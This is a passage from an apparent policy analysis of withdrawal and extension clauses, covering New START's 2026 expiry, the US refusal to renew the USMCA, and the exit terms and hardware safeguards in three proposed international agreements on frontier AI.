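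Suspending the whole treaty would probably do more harm to the suspending state than Russia's partial suspension did. If a government openly exceeds a limit on missiles, its partner has both a reason and a right to stop complying, and the treaty has then effectively ended. Suspension works best for a state that wants to keep the other side bound. Russia had already suspended a treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2007, and did not formally leave it until 2023.

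It is unclear how well Russia kept its promise to observe the limits. FAS notes that the State Department found no large-scale activity above them, but judged that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of 2024. NTI's *The End of New START* adds that, without inspections, the department could not confirm Russia's compliance in any of its last three reports. Schneider thinks it likely that Russia secretly added warheads to its missiles, a claim the suspension made impossible to disprove.

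### Why neither side gave notice

Threats to leave the treaty were fairly common. As early as 2014, a Russian official raised the possibility of withdrawal because an American warship with missile defences had moved to Spain, but Russia did not withdraw.

Trump returned to office in January 2025 with a year of the treaty left. If he had given notice on his first day, the United States would have been free of the limits in late April, a little over nine months early. It could have done little with those months, since both countries had planned their new weapons on the assumption that the limits would hold. The model suggests that a government in this position should wait. Trump did wait, but he may just not have thought much about the treaty. In July 2025 he said that losing the limits would be "a big problem for the world".

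The five-year extension probably helped keep the treaty's limits in force. The regular dialogue on strategic weapons ended in 2022, after the invasion. If the treaty had needed fresh consent every year, either government could have ended it during the war by not answering a renewal request. By 2023, members of the House Armed Services Committee were calling Biden's extension "naive". But ending the treaty early required a formal notice, which neither government sent. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Russia seems to have wanted the numerical limits to continue anyway and might have agreed to each renewal. Still, this is one of the better examples of an extension keeping limits in force that two hostile governments might not have renewed.

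### The second deadline

By 2025 the parties had already used the full extension the treaty allowed. A binding renewal would have needed a new agreement, and the Senate had declared in 2010 that further arms reductions should come only through the treaty process. The two presidents could still make non-binding political promises.

On 22 September 2025, Putin offered to have Russia observe New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States "acts in a similar spirit" (Liang, 2025, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*). He did not ask for a signed agreement or an American announcement, but he warned that the arrangement would fail if the United States upset the balance, for example by preparing to put missile interceptors in space. He did not offer to bring back inspections, so in substance he was proposing another year of the suspended treaty.

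Trump told a reporter in October that this "sounds like a good idea to me". By January he had cooled, saying "If it expires, it expires" (Kimball 2026, *Trump on New START*). On 4 February the Russian foreign ministry said it had still received no formal reply. American and Russian officials meeting in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The Kremlin confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not.

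The treaty expired the next day. *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START* (Sasipornkarn, 2026) reported that Trump wrote that the treaty had been "badly negotiated" and that Russia was violating it, and called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that, since Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023, keeping to it would have bound only the United States. The suspension hurt Russia here, because it gave Washington a good excuse to let the treaty go and so lowered L for the United States.

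Because an extension needed both governments' consent, Washington could use the approaching expiry date in 2020 to make demands, and Moscow could refuse them. In 2026 Washington could leave without sending the kind of letter it had sent to leave the ABM Treaty, which listed extraordinary events. Moscow gained mostly in public relations. Putin's offer required so little that a joint failure to negotiate looked like an American refusal. Russia's envoy in Geneva was still blaming Washington in July, in Sputnik's *New START Not Extended Due to US Push to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026), and China's disarmament ambassador had urged the United States to accept the offer. Rubio blamed Russia. If either government had withdrawn, there would have been less room to dispute who was responsible.

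### Since the expiry

On 11 February Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov kept Russia's offer open in a different form, telling parliament that Russia was observing the limits and would continue "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Washington and Moscow had both made such statements when the SALT I agreement lapsed in 1977, but this time only Moscow did.

The United States kept open the option of deploying more warheads. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February that the country had warheads in reserve that it could deploy if the president ordered it. Within days the government was considering a larger arsenal, according to Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026). Congress had already provided $62 million for work starting in March 2026 to reopen submarine missile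 tubes that the navy had disabled to comply with the treaty.

Little diplomacy followed. American officials proposed multilateral talks including China, but China declined. In August, six months after the expiry, the Russian newspaper Kommersant quoted a source as saying that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in further initiatives. In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take so long (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

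Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). It also gave no timetable, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). However, Xi left out China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts first. Supporters of the American policy could call this a first result, though a thin one, of refusing to settle for a treaty with Russia alone. Trump said that morning that China had answered his requests by asking whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. In December there were still no negotiations with either country, as the Arms Control Association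 complained in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

### What declining the offer cost

The best argument for declining is China's growing arsenal. The Pentagon estimates that China's stockpile is in the low 600s of warheads, nearly three times what it was in 2020, and expects it to reach 1,000 by 2030. Schneider argues that the United States needs more deployed warheads to deter two large rivals at once, and that adding them to existing missiles is the only quick way to get them. Charles Richard, a retired admiral who commanded American nuclear forces, told senators in February that a one-year extension without verification would constrain the United States more than Russia, according to the Washington Examiner's *Farewell to arms control*.

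Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, disagreed at the same hearing. She said that another year of limits would not harm the American response to China (quoted in *With New START Set to Expire, Experts Foresee a New Era*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). She worried that Russia could add warheads faster, leaving the United States to face Russian and Chinese build-ups at the same time. Most of the specialists whose views Russia Matters collected also favoured another year.

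Gottemoeller seems to be right about the single year. FAS estimates that the United States could load bombers within days or weeks, but that adding a realistic 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines would take many months, because each boat has to return to port. Refilling 50 empty silos would take several years. Washington would therefore have lost little by accepting limits for twelve months.

The United States has not visibly lost much by declining Putin's offer. Russia says it is keeping to the limits anyway, so the United States has received roughly what he offered without promising anything. High-level contacts between the two militaries resumed the week the treaty expired. L looks low, and lower than many arms control advocates expected, though without inspections or data exchanges outsiders cannot be sure what Russia has deployed.

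Washington may have lost a year of talks, including a chance to ask for inspections in return for accepting the offer. But it's doubtful that the talks would have happened. Two days before the expiry, Ryabkov said that Russia would need "far-reaching shifts" in American policy before any strategic dialogue. The offered year would have run out in February 2027 in any case.

The consequences of expiry could still get worse. If the United States reopens the submarine tubes and exceeds the old limits, Lavrov's condition will no longer be met, and Russia can then add warheads without giving three months' notice.

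## The US–Mexico–Canada trade agreement, 2026: declining to renew without withdrawing

The United States was free of New START's limits as soon as the treaty expired in February 2026. When it declined to renew the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) five months later, it remained bound because the agreement still had ten years to run. The USMCA replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) on 1 July 2020 and kept most trade among the three countries free of duties. Its last chapter contains both a withdrawal right and an extension rule, and the American government publicly chose to decline the extension rather than withdraw.

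### Two exits in one chapter

Article 34.6 allows any party to withdraw on six months' written notice without giving a reason, and the agreement then continues between the other two (International Trade Administration, *Final Provisions*, 2023).

Article 34.7 sets a term of 16 years, which ends on 1 July 2036. It also required the three governments to hold a "joint review" on the sixth anniversary, 1 July 2026, when each head of government would say in writing whether their country wanted another 16 years. If all three did, the agreement would be extended and the next review would follow within six years. If any of them did not, the governments must hold a review every year until the agreement expires. The three leaders can still extend it at any time before then by confirming in writing that they want to.

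*US declines to extend the USMCA* (2026), a note by the law firm DLA Piper, counts the 16 years from the review, which would have moved the expiry date to July 2042. On that reading, if all three countries had agreed to extend in 2026, they would have added only six years to the existing term. The wording could also mean 16 years added to the 2036 expiry date.

Among rules that need every party's consent, this one is unusual because the first decision comes ten years before the agreement would lapse. A government that refuses in year six keeps all its benefits for the time being and has a decade to change its mind.

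A lapse would also end the agreement between Canada and Mexico, whereas an American withdrawal would leave it in force between them. This matters less because both countries also belong to a Pacific trade agreement that the United States left in 2017.

### Who wanted an end date

The first Trump administration proposed a "sunset clause" under which the president would decide after five years whether to continue the new agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026), a trade official argued that the clause would keep agreements from going out of date, and that "it takes a fair amount of political pressure" to get countries to work on them. Canada and Mexico objected that investors would never know how long the rules would last. Much of American business and some members of Congress agreed. The governments settled on a 16-year term with a review after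 six years.

Robert Lighthizer, the US trade representative who negotiated the agreement, told Congress in 2019 that the clause ensured the United States would never again have "permanently given away its economic leverage". His successor Jamieson Greer quoted this with approval in *Opening Statement for House Ways and Means and Senate Finance Committees* (Greer 2025).

Lighthizer's claim about NAFTA was wrong if taken literally. NAFTA had no end date, but the United States could leave on six months' notice, and Trump threatened to do so several times while the new agreement was under negotiation. The United States therefore still had leverage, though using it would have been expensive. The sunset clause let the United States apply pressure without ending duty-free trade six months later.

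Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* (2026) gives a more generous account of the clause. Congress had paid little attention to NAFTA after approving it, while candidates went on attacking it. Regular reviews were supposed to make governments defend the agreement or improve it. Lighthizer also made this argument, saying that Congress would have more oversight than it had over "eternal" agreements. But both purposes require governments to take the possibility of expiry seriously, and in 2026 the American government was more interested in the leverage.

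### The review of July 2026

Greer asked the American public for comments in September 2025 and received 1,514. Nearly 150 witnesses testified over three days in December. Most supported the agreement, but nearly everyone wanted part of it changed. Greer told Congress that month that a "rubberstamp" was not in the national interest and that he would recommend renewal only if Mexico and Canada resolved a list of American complaints.

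He wanted Mexico to use fewer parts from outside North America, better enforce labour and environmental law, and change energy policies that favour state companies. His complaints about Canada included limits on American dairy products, laws on online streaming and news, and provincial bans on American alcohol. He asked both countries for stricter rules of origin, which set how much of a product must come from the region for it to cross the border duty-free. He also wanted them to bring their tariffs, export controls and screening of foreign investment closer to American policy.

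Trump's own position was less clear. In February 2026 he was asking aides why he should not withdraw from the agreement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Privately Weighs Quitting USMCA Trade Pact He Signed* (2026). Two weeks before the review he said he would rather not have the agreement, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump says he would rather not have CUSMA* (2026), which uses the agreement's Canadian name.

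Canada had backed renewal in a letter of 1 June, and Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, announced on 30 June that she had signed a request for another 16 years. The three governments met online the next day. USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026) said that the United States "did not agree to renew the USMCA in its current form" and that the agreement remained in force. White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026) advised companies that every right and obligation under the agreement still applied.

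### Mexico negotiates, Canada walks out

Washington chose to negotiate with its partners separately. It had held two rounds of talks with Mexico before the review. According to the America First Policy Institute (2026), a think tank close to Trump, a third round in late July covered subjects including steel, cars, farming, labour and electronic payments, and the two governments planned a fourth for September.

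Mexico has made real concessions. By December 2025 it had changed its intellectual property rules and made customs errors easier to correct. In the months before December 2026 it created a system for screening foreign investment in sensitive industries and improved its monitoring of steel and aluminium imports, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ. Investment screening was on Greer's list, so this looks like a result of the refusal to renew. But Mexico also wants lower American tariffs on its steel, aluminium and cars, and it made its earlier concessions before anyone had refused to renew. It may be making concessions more to get tariff relief than to secure renewal.

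Canada, by contrast, had not begun detailed negotiations on the review by July, and in August it walked out of talks on tariffs. Prime Minister Mark Carney said the Americans had tried to limit Canada's trade deals with other countries, threatened its protections for language and culture, and insisted on steep tariffs on some vehicles. Greer disputed parts of this account, according to *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact* (Percival 2026).

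The United States then put tariffs of 50 per cent on a range of Canadian goods. Canada retaliated in September against American goods worth C$27.6 billion, and the United States banned some Canadian products, including alcoholic drinks and motorcycles. Trump also threatened to double the tariff on Canadian cars to 50 per cent from 1 January 2027. In November Carney and Xi Jinping agreed to ease restrictions on some goods traded between Canada and China, including Canadian pork and Chinese steel. Canada seems to be trying to replace American trade, as the Soviet Union did by buying grain elsewhere when the United States restricted sales, though Canada has far more trade to replace.

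Canada retaliated against the tariffs. The US refusal to renew brought no comparable penalty, and some members of Congress and industry groups praised it as a chance to get a better agreement. This is the best evidence that a state can decline to renew with few consequences. A notice of withdrawal would probably have met a harsher reaction.

By late November the mood had improved. In an interview quoted in *Trump administration signals opening for Canada trade deal* (Percival 2026), Greer said that Washington and Ottawa were "fairly close on finding a landing zone". On 2 December he said the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December could produce interim deals with both neighbours, though *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20* (EconoTimes 2026) noted that technical talks might have to continue afterwards.

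### Nine and a half years

If the United States had given notice of withdrawal on the day of the review, it would have been free of the treaty on 1 January 2027. By declining to renew, it can be free on 1 July 2036 at the earliest. Withdrawal would have freed it 114 months (nine and a half years) sooner. Under the condition for leaving mid-term, it should have withdrawn if those extra months of freedom were worth more than W minus L.

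If withdrawing costs 30 and a lapse costs 5, as in the earlier illustration, and the extension would have added six years, a state that values each month of freedom at 0.2 would do what the United States did. It would refuse the extension, because 72 months of freedom are worth 14.4, more than the 5 a lapse would cost. It would not withdraw, because the 114 months of freedom gained by withdrawing are worth 22.8, less than the extra 25 that withdrawing costs compared with waiting.

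Under a majority vote, Canada and Mexico would have extended the agreement by two to one. The same state would then have been bound until 2042 unless it withdrew. Leaving at once would have given it 186 months outside the agreement, worth 37.2, against a loss of 30, so it would have given notice. With these numbers, the veto over renewal keeps the leading state in the agreement for another ten years, because it can wait and leave later at a smaller loss.

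The example assumes a state that wants to be free of the agreement, and the United States may not want that. Trump's remarks suggest he would be glad to see it end, but his negotiators spent the year asking for changes to it.

### Why not withdraw?

American industry had a great deal to lose. Mexico and Canada were the United States' two largest trading partners in 2025, with goods trade of $872 billion and $716 billion respectively, according to *What 'Not Renewed' Means* (Blanco, 2026). Each bought about 15 per cent of American goods exports. Companies have also spread production across the borders. A car assembled in central Mexico, for example, may have a frame from northern Mexico and an engine from the United States. About 30 cents of every dollar of manufactured goods that Americans import from Mexico pays for American content.

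A lapse in 2036 would disrupt the same factories, so much of this loss belongs in both L and W. But companies would have ten years to prepare for a lapse and only six months for a withdrawal. Much of the damage from withdrawal would have come from its speed, which is usually an advantage to a state leaving an arms treaty. A notice sent in July would have caused that damage in the middle of a congressional election campaign.

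Concern for industry cannot fully explain why the United States stayed, since the same administration put heavy tariffs on trade with both neighbours. The tariffs suggest that it also stayed because it already had much of the freedom it wanted. The August duties on Canadian goods have no general exemption for products that qualify under the USMCA (Percival, 2026, *Canada eyes trade deal with Trump within two weeks*). Lawyers disagree about whether the separate tariffs that Washington justifies on national security grounds comply with American trade agreements. Either way, the United States can tax many of the imports it wants to tax while its exporters keep most of their access to Mexico and Canada. Russia similarly suspended inspections under New START but kept the limits on American warheads.

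Withdrawal might also have been illegal under American law. Both houses of Congress approved the USMCA by statute, as is common for trade agreements. The Office of Legal Counsel (2018), the Justice Department's advisory office, distinguishes this method from a treaty, which needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate. The Senate Finance Committee said in 2020 that the country needs Congress's consent to leave a trade agreement that Congress has approved. The Congressional Research Service found no statute that expressly lets a president end NAFTA alone. But Public Citizen's *Memo*, from a consumer group that criticised NAFTA, argues that a president may end the country's international obligations by giving notice.

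An importer charged new duties after a withdrawal could show the personal injury that the members of Congress who sued over the ABM Treaty lacked. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute told KRDO, a Colorado television station, that a withdrawal would almost certainly face lawsuits. Peck (2019), in *Withdrawing from NAFTA*, adds that Congress could use its constitutional power over foreign commerce to stop a president from withdrawing unilaterally. Withdrawal would still be possible, but these challenges could leave companies and foreign governments unsure for months whether the United States was still a party. Declining to renew is legally safer because it changes no tariff and so gives importers little to sue over, though there is some debate about whether a president can make that decision alone either.

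The remaining explanation is that a threat is more useful while a government can still carry it out. Greer said in December 2025 that withdrawal was "always a scenario", according to *US trade official says USMCA withdrawal 'always' a possibility* (Palmer 2025). Washington could have given notice and used the six months as a deadline for talks, as it did with the Universal Postal Union. But if Mexico and Canada had not conceded enough by the deadline, Trump would have had to leave or revoke the notice, and revoking it would have made his next threat harder to believe. Declining to renew avoids that choice. It also avoids signing an extension, a new promise that would have made a later withdrawal look worse.

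These explanations are compatible, and outsiders cannot tell how much each one influenced Trump. The tariffs probably mattered more than the legal doubts, because a president who can already impose 50 per cent duties on a partner's goods has less reason to find out whether he may leave the agreement.

### What uncertainty does to investment

Canada and Mexico opposed the sunset clause because they thought it would discourage investment. Many companies and lawyers still think so. DLA Piper warns that yearly reviews create uncertainty for investors with long-term commitments in North America, and Lincicome expected long negotiations to disrupt companies' plans. Some members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) who supported Greer's negotiations told him in August that the agreement had given companies the certainty to bring production back to the United States. If they are right, refusing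 to renew it puts some of that production at risk.

These are all opinions, and the effect on investment after July 2026 is not yet visible in data. The clause alone seems to have done no great harm, since the stock of American direct investment in Mexico grew by 44 per cent between 2020 and 2024, according to Blanco. But throughout that period the review was at least 18 months away, and many companies were moving production closer to the United States for other reasons.

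An extension would have given investors very little legal protection. A company that opened a factory in Mexico in 2026 could lose duty-free access to the American market six months after a notice of withdrawal, whether the agreement was due to end in 2036 or 2042. If companies still care about renewal, they must either think withdrawal is unlikely or treat renewal as a sign of what Washington intends. The second explanation seems more plausible after a year in which the president publicly wondered whether to leave.

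The uncertainty probably also hurts Mexico and Canada more than the United States. A company worried about access to the American market can avoid the problem by building in the United States, as Trump wants. If enough companies do this, each year without a renewal increases the pressure on Mexico and Canada without any new American action. American manufacturers that depend on Mexican parts would still suffer.

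### A refusal that Washington can repeat

Under Article 34.7, a party can refuse to renew the agreement in 2026, remain in it, and refuse again at every yearly review until 2036. It can therefore still threaten to let the agreement end after refusing to renew, whereas Reagan could no longer threaten to end the exchange agreements with Moscow once he had let them expire in 1982. If the party gets what it wants, the three countries can complete the renewal by signing.

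The extension rule therefore did not hold the United States to a longer term, and could not have, because all three countries must agree to an extension. It gave the United States a way to apply pressure, with less harm to itself than a notice of withdrawal, that it can use again. Canada and Mexico had negotiated the sunset period up from five years to 16, but the six-year review gave back part of that gain.

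The pressure is limited because Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the president who could let the agreement lapse will be elected in 2032. Canada and Mexico can hope for a friendlier successor, as Moscow did in late 2020, but waiting is harder for them because the American tariffs apply in the meantime. Those tariffs are also the main reason to doubt that the clause accounts for much of the pressure. Lighthizer credited the steel and aluminium tariffs of 2018 with opening the way to the USMCA, and Washington had no sunset clause then. If the United States lifted its tariffs and kept only its refusal to renew, Mexico would probably concede much less.

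Steve Verheul, Canada's former chief negotiator for the USMCA, warned in early December that an interim deal could make some American tariffs permanent, and he questioned whether Canada should make concessions before the wider talks on the agreement's future. Canada's current negotiator, Janice Charette, has already told Parliament to prepare for a world without fully tariff-free trade. If Canada makes concessions in Miami in exchange for lower tariffs, it will still lack a renewal and will have less to offer for one.

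Congress may try to reduce the president's leverage. Democrats have said that ending the trade war with Canada will be a priority when they take control in January, but they would need Republican votes to override a veto. They will at least learn what Trump wants, because the U.S. Code (2023) requires the trade representative to report to Congress at least 70 days before each yearly review. The governments have not set a date for the next review, according to the Congressional Research Service. If they meet on 1 July 2027, the report is due by 22 April.

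## Proposed AI agreements: what a leading state could do under each

The USMCA still had ten years left when the United States declined to renew it. In AI, the leading state is only months ahead of the next, so a treaty's notice period alone can last longer than that lead. No treaty limiting AI development is in force, but three recent proposals are specific enough to compare. Two would limit how far anyone may develop AI, and the third would create a joint project to build the most advanced systems.

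### The exit terms

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines an agreement among China and the NATO countries that caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. Training is the stage when a system acquires its abilities. The cap would slow progress but not stop it, because better data and algorithms would still improve systems trained within the limit.

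The agreement would end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on those conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A party could also withdraw on four months' notice by citing extraordinary events.

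The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American group that expects superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, to cause human extinction if it is built with present methods. Its full draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would have the United States and China lead a worldwide ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, a little below what several strong models of 2025 had used. The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms and require states to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities.

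The MIRI draft has unlimited duration, but its supreme-interests clause lets a state withdraw with 12 months' notice. During those months, the departing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI once it has left. It must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently inoperable. After it leaves, the remaining parties keep the right to stop it from building superintelligence, at first by sanctions and as a last resort by sabotage or military strikes.

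The third proposal comes from *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper describes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the project's approval for training runs above 10^27 operations. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes.

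A plain-English treaty text in an appendix describes the arrangement as interim. Definitive arrangements must follow within five years of AGI being developed or by 2045, whichever is sooner. The text has no withdrawal clause and no rule for what happens if the members miss that deadline. Forethought presents the note as unfinished and expects many of its details to be wrong, so the gap may be an oversight.

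The main part of the note also proposes physical safeguards that are not in the treaty text. The leaders of all nine founding members would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres. The project would encrypt each model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) and divide them among the founders, two thirds of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

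### Wanting out in year three

Suppose the United States joins one of these agreements and decides exactly three years later that it no longer wants to be bound by it, perhaps because it has a new president.

Under Finke's terms, the leading state could give notice immediately and be free in month 40, or wait until month 60, refuse the two-year extension and let the agreement lapse. With W at 30 and L at 5, as in the earlier illustration, it would leave early only if the extra 20 months of freedom were worth more than 25, which means b above 1.25. The extension rule therefore gives the leading state a less damaging exit in month 60 and a reason to keep complying until then.

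Finke mentions a variation in which a chosen group of parties could move the agreement into its next phase without the others. A leading state outside that group could be bound for longer than five years unless it withdrew, so the United States would surely insist on being in the group.

Under the MIRI draft, the decision would coincide with the first review conference, three years after the treaty takes effect. The conference cannot end the treaty. The United States could propose looser limits, but amendments need the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so China could block them. If the United States gave notice, it would be free of the treaty in month 48 but would no longer have its large chip clusters. It would have to rebuild them while the remaining parties tried to stop anyone from selling it chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that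 a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure if existing chips and the supply chain for new ones were gone.

Forethought's treaty text gives no clear exit date for the United States. Under the default rule in Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, the United States would have to establish that the treaty implies a right to withdraw. It could then leave 12 months after giving notice, in month 48 at the earliest. Otherwise, it would need every other member's consent.

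But the United States might not need to leave. Most decisions require a simple majority, which it has by itself. The project sets the limit on outside training runs and approves exceptions to it, and the appendix does not list either power as a major decision. Under the current text, the United States could apparently raise the limit until it no longer restricted anyone.

Major decisions, including amending and enforcing the treaty, require two thirds of the votes. The other members have at most 48 per cent, so they could never vote to enforce the treaty against the United States. The United States, however, might be able to amend the treaty alone. The project would offer 23 per cent of its shares to new investors, and companies that bought them would get no vote. If companies bought all of them and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5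 per cent, just over two thirds. The main part of the note prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, but the treaty text omits that condition.

| Proposal | Earliest lawful exit | What the extension rule changes | What physically stops or slows the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finke | Month 40 by withdrawal, month 60 by lapse | It lets the United States leave at month 60 and lose L instead of W | Nothing |
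| Scher and colleagues | Month 48 | There is none | The loss of its chip clusters during the notice period, if it cooperates, and sabotage or attack if it does not |
| Forethought | None stated; perhaps month 48 | There is none, and the United States can block the definitive arrangements | Kill switches, divided weights and the location of half the project's computing power abroad |

### How far ahead is the leader?

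Finke assumes that the United States leads China by about seven months. The figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

More recent estimates mostly show a similar or smaller lead. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

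Four to eight months seems a fair range for the US lead over China in released models in mid-2026. Some analysts think the lead has almost gone. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the same model on hacking tasks and found it well below the best recent systems (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). These comparisons understate the lead of a company that holds back its strongest model.

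These figures don't show what the lead would be three years into a treaty. If both countries could train only up to the same limit, China's best models would probably draw close to the American ones. The remaining American advantage would be mostly in chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. On the day the limits ended, the United States could start much larger training runs than China could.

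Finke also gives construction times. The fastest frontier data centre took around four months to build, and the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre, which would draw about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, allows 12 months. Few projects are this fast. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gave a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the gigawatt-scale sites that Epoch AI was tracking. By November 2026, Epoch AI described the largest sites as going from empty land to operation in under two years.

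A country that kept the buildings and lost only the chips could restart faster, though it would still need new chips. In its estimates, Epoch AI allows about 150 days between finishing a building's roof and switching on the first computers, to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network.

### What notice gives the others

Finke's agreement caps training but lets companies keep using AI, so their data centres would still be running if a leading state decided to resume larger training runs. Its companies could start one within days or weeks of that decision without building anything first, though the run itself might take months. By contrast, a government that left the naval treaty of 1922 still needed years to build a battleship.

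Four months' notice therefore does little to stop the United States from resuming. It mainly gives the other parties time to react. Suppose that the United States is seven months ahead when it gives notice, and that China gives its own notice a month later. China is then free one month after the United States, and the lead grows to about eight months. If the United States had instead resumed in secret and China had found out after four months, the lead would have grown to 11 months. (This assumes that both would progress at the same speed, which is generous to China if it has fewer chips.)

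The other parties could also use the warning to protect their banks and power grids against more capable AI, or to negotiate, since a state may revoke its notice of withdrawal. None of this works if the leading state ignores the notice period, as the United States did under the Paris Agreement. The other parties would then depend on inspectors to warn them quickly.

Finke chose four months' notice for nearly the opposite reason. Finke worried that a country outside the agreement might suddenly acquire enough chips to match the members and start building. If that country can finish a data centre in four months and a member must give 12 months' notice, the outsider has an eight-month head start. A four-month notice period would let the member respond in time.

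A shorter notice period gives the leading state more protection against outsiders but gives the other members less protection against the leading state. The newer construction figures support a longer period than Finke recommends. If an outsider needs a year or two to build a large enough site, and satellites can detect the construction, a member could give 12 months' notice when construction began and be free of the treaty at about the time the site opened. Finke allows for this, noting that four months assumes no reliable way to predict or prevent an outsider's growth. It would be harder to anticipate an outsider that put smuggled chips in a finished building.

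Rivals inside the agreement would also benefit from a longer notice period. On Finke's figures, a country that needed 12 months to build a large data centre would still be eight months from finishing when a four-month notice period ended. With 12 months' notice, it could have the site ready by the day the leading state was free of the agreement.

What the leading state can do on that day also grows while the treaty is in force. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If companies kept up that pace for ordinary commercial use, the largest site would be about 35 times as powerful after three years. A cap on training would reduce the reason to build such sites, so the real growth would probably be slower. But an agreement that limits only training still allows the data centres that make a quick exit possible.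 MIRI's requirement to monitor every large cluster is partly an attempt to deal with this.

### Can anything physically hold it?

Finke assumes that no party can switch off another's chips. States would comply mainly to protect their reputations, and a determined leading state could resume.

The MIRI draft depends heavily on the departing state's cooperation when that state is the United States or China, even though the draft looks much tougher. The Executive Council decides by consensus, according to MIRI's *Summary*, and both countries sit on it. The Council must approve any short-notice inspection and the place where a departing state sends its chips. The United States would keep its vote during its 12 months' notice, so it could block either. It would still have a duty to disable the chips, but the Council could not find it in breach without its consent.

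Other parties can use sabotage or force without the Council's approval, although the Council reviews the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions and attacks on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons. China would have to be extremely frightened of superintelligence to bomb a data centre in Texas, and the United States would know that. The parties also promise not to retaliate against such measures, but a state that has left the treaty is no longer bound by that promise. The draft's commentary concedes that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

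Scher and colleagues list some stronger measures that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters. Manufacturers could build locks into new chips that shut the chips down unless several governments keep renewing their approval. Countries could also put their most important clusters in a third country, which could confiscate them if the owner left the treaty.

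The kill switch would be the easiest safeguard to defeat for a government that wanted to seize the hardware on its own soil. If the switch works by sending a signal, soldiers can surround the building and engineers can cut the cable before anyone abroad reacts. A lock that needs regular approval is safer, because cutting the cable also stops the approvals. How well it protects the chips depends on how often they need renewal and whether the host country's engineers can get around the lock. Nobody has tried to get around a lock designed to resist a superpower. With the chips in their possession and a large budget, the engineers might eventually succeed, or they might destroy the chips in the attempt.

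Forethought intends its kill switches for the case in which the United States takes over the data centres once they have produced AGI. Half of the project's computing power would be on American territory, so the United States would have to disable the switches there and manage without the other half. It would also need at least five of the other eight founders to agree to decrypt the model weights. But a model normally has to be decrypted somewhere to run, so a sudden seizure might capture a working copy.

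Giving nine leaders access to the switches also creates the risk that any one of them could shut the project down by mistake or in a quarrel. A footnote to the Forethought note says that the United States plausibly would not accept the arrangement, and suggests letting each founder own a fraction of the chips and destroy only its own. That is easier to accept, but the United States would keep every chip it owned if it left.

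### Would a leading state sign?

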